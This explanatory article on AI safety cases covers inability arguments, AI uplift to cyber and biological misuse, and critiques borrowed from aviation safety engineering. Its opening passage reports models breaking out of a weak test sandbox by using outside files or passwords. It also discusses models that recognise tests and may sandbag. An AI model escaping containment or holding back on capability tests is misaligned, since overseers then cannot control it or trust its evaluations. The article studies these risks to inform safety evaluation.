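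In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weak sandbox, an enclosed test system, and gave them tasks that they could usually solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The newest model may be better behaved, or it may have recognised more of the scenarios as tests. The experiment measured the models' behaviour rather than their abilities, but a model that recognises a test of its abilities could also hold back.

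A model can suspect that it is being tested without sandbagging. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but acknowledges as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than it believes. Fine-tuning a model to do the task helps guard against sandbagging by making it harder for the model to hold back.

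The inability argument is therefore most convincing for weak models. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold, because small errors in the tasks, the pass mark or the elicitation then matter more. Clymer and colleagues rate the argument's "scalability" as weak. They expect a model able to automate half of all mental work in a large economy to also have some of the dangerous capabilities on their list.

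### When AI supplies the missing skill

Many older capability-limit arguments assume that few people have the skill to cause harm. Smart-card evaluators rate an attack as harder if it needs an expert, plant operators expect outsiders to know little about their equipment, and governments assume that few people could rebuild an extinct virus. An AI model can weaken these arguments by supplying that skill, even if the card, the plant and the virus stay the same.

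Suppose 10,000 people in the world want to cause mass deaths with a disease, and one person in 100,000 has the skill to do it. If intent and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. A model that raised the share of people with the skill to one in 1,000 would raise the expected number to 10. The figures are invented, but they show why a model that only helps people of average ability could still matter a great deal.

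The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. Anthropic wrote in its September misuse report that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" (quoted in Scripps News, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). AISI's simulated attacks also suggest this, although the networks had no active defenders and the model started with access to them.

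In biology, the same Anthropic report identified about 35 potentially worrying research projects in 30 days of use. The company could not be certain that anyone intended harm, and the people in its published examples were trained working scientists. Better evidence about beginners comes from AISI, which found that models were eroding "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. For example, models might cut the time it takes to design plasmids, the rings of DNA that genetic engineers use, from weeks to days.

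But a lack of skill may not be the only obstacle to an attack, or the main one. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that researchers find it hard to identify what has prevented biological attacks, and harder still to know whether AI is changing that. A would-be attacker also needs materials and equipment, and David Manheim, a researcher quoted in the article, says most people don't want to commit terrorism.

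Defenders can use the same skills. Mozilla worked with Anthropic through 2026 to find flaws in its Firefox browser, and says each round has left fewer and subtler flaws. Anthropic's models have also found new attacks on encryption, which lets cryptographers replace a weak scheme before criminals discover the flaw. But owners of old smart cards and factory controllers often can't install the fixes.

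Anyone whose safety argument relies on scarce skill can use AI to recheck it. For example, a smart-card laboratory could give a proficient tester a current model and see whether the tester can do an expert's part of an attack. If so, the laboratory should lower the attack's difficulty score.

### Do nuclear power and aviation mislead?

Some AI safety researchers think nuclear power and aviation are bad precedents for AI. An aircraft has a huge number of parts, but engineers understand and can test each one, and the difficulty is managing them together. The software around an AI model may be simple, but the model itself is a single component that nobody understands well. The dangers also come from adversaries, who may include the model as well as its users. These researchers think protecting a company from a dishonest employee is a closer comparison.

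This is a good reason not to copy the failure rates of aircraft parts into an argument about AI, but a weaker objection to safety cases in general, because smart-card evaluators and cryptographers also write down exactly which attacks they claim a system can resist. Defenders of safety cases add that if nobody can make a convincing one for a powerful model, people should know that before they release it. Critics answer that companies under competitive pressure will probably release it anyway.

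Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from traditional safety engineering, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they note that engineers start an aircraft's safety case when they start designing the aircraft, and base it on decisions made throughout development as well as on test results. But inability arguments usually begin with a finished model. Feakins and colleagues want developers to keep a record of hazards from the start and consider, for example, changing the training to limit what the model learns about weapons.

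They also criticise the cyber template for supporting its claim about entirely new kinds of attack directly with evidence, such as a monitoring plan, without an argument for why that evidence is enough.

Goemans and colleagues had described their template as only a proof of concept for release decisions, and it does cover monitoring and revision afterwards. A fuller defence is that careful design proves less for AI than for aircraft. An engineer chooses how thick to make a wing, but an AI developer often has to test a finished model to find out what it can do. Feakins and colleagues accept that developers can't completely remove dangerous knowledge from very large amounts of training data, so the argument will have to rely more on testing.

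They also answer Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They think his criticism fits "paper safety", in which people write the document to approve a decision they have already made.

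To counter one-sided safety cases, Clymer and colleagues proposed that outside experts write a "risk case" against releasing the model. Evaluators would weigh it against the developer's safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that they were originally proposed to replace safety cases, not to accompany them.
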